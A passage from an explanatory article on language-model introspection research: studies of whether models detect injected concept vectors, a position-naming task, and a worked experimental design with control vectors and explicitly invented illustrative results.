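Word bias better explains how models name the concept. When Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the vector. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. The model still reported injections about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less, especially when the injection was at a middle or late layer. In the normal set-up, correct names tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. The model seems to first detect that something is unusual, and continued steering then makes the right word more likely.

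Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only at a larger norm, matched to concept vectors at strength 8 instead of the usual 2. Even then, it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. These few detections suggest that detection doesn't require a recognisable concept.

It is less clear what the model detects. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. That might have been a reasonable choice for an unusual state, since the only other option was "no injection". But when they added an option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.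 They tested open models because outsiders can't inject vectors into Claude, so their result doesn't show that Claude would also fail.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that a model can't easily solve through word bias. The researchers injected a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A vector for bread may make the word "bread" more likely, but there is no reason to expect it to make "6" more likely when injected at position 6 and "3" more likely when injected at position 3. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own text.

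| Model | Correct position after injection | Correct "none" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, and random vectors of the same norm scored below that. The researchers chose the layer and strength on separate data, but kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best, so the accuracy applies to easily located concepts. If the random vectors didn't go through a similar selection, the comparison exaggerates the concepts' advantage.

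Even so, the correctly reported positions are strong evidence that a report can depend on the injection itself. When Zou and colleagues redirected one or two attention heads to a different labelled token, that token's position became the model's most frequent answer. This shows that attention heads can carry information about the injection to the answer. Whether such a report counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could report tampering whenever an activation's norm exceeded a threshold, without representing anything about the model's own states. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspective if the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

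### A worked design

The hotel reviews are an example of how to use the controls together. The model reads a description of a stay and begins its review with a rating from one to five. Five is the best rating in half the prompts and the worst in the other half, so a preference for a particular digit cancels out. The target behaviour is the share of reviews that give one of the best two ratings. The unrelated behaviour is how often the model refuses borderline requests, which general disturbance can also change. A judge who doesn't know the condition scores each review's coherence from 0 to 100.

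The experiment has four steps:

1. Build the cheerfulness vector from the 200 pairs of diary entries.
2. Make 50 vectors of each of the four control types, and 50 noisy copies of the model, each with its own random seed.
3. On 100 calibration prompts, try every vector at 5 layers and 4 norms, and every noisy copy at 20 values of σ. Keep the setting with the most positive ratings among those that lower coherence by no more than 5 points.
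4. Test each chosen setting on 400 new review prompts and a separate set of borderline requests.

Every vector and every noisy copy gets 20 settings, so none has an advantage in the search. The limit on coherence also provides a common standard for weight noise and activation vectors, whose sizes aren't directly comparable. The ratings alone take about 600,000 answers. These invented results would be good evidence for a specific effect:

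| Condition | Positive ratings (median) | Positive ratings (highest of 50) | Refusals (median) | Coherence (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 40% | – | 30% | 90 |
| Cheerfulness vector | 72% | – | 29% | 86 |
| Isotropic vectors | 43% | 49% | 28% | 88 |
| Averaged random differences | 46% | 58% | 22% | 86 |
| Unrelated-concept vectors | 47% | 66% | 21% | 86 |
| Shuffled-label vectors | 46% | 60% | 24% | 86 |
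| Weight noise | 44% | 53% | 17% | 86 |

The cheerfulness vector beats all 50 controls of each of the five types, so *p* is 1/51 in every comparison. The researcher doesn't need to correct for running five tests, because the conclusion requires the vector to pass all five. If 12 unrelated-concept vectors had reached 72%, *p* would have been 13/51, or 0.25, for that comparison. Many meaningful vectors would then improve the ratings, so the result would be poor evidence for cheerfulness.

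Refusal rates help to distinguish a specific effect from general disturbance. Weight noise lowers the refusal rate from 30% to 17% but barely changes the ratings. At the same coherence, the cheerfulness vector changes the ratings but has little effect on refusals. If both only disturbed the model in general, the one with the larger effect on ratings should also have had the larger effect on refusals.

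The holidays in the diary entries could still explain the improvement in ratings. The researcher should take this explanation seriously if the unrelated-concept vector that reached 66% turned out to be the one for beaches. More random vectors wouldn't test this explanation. The researcher could instead build a new cheerfulness vector from entries about ordinary working days and check whether it improves the ratings as much.
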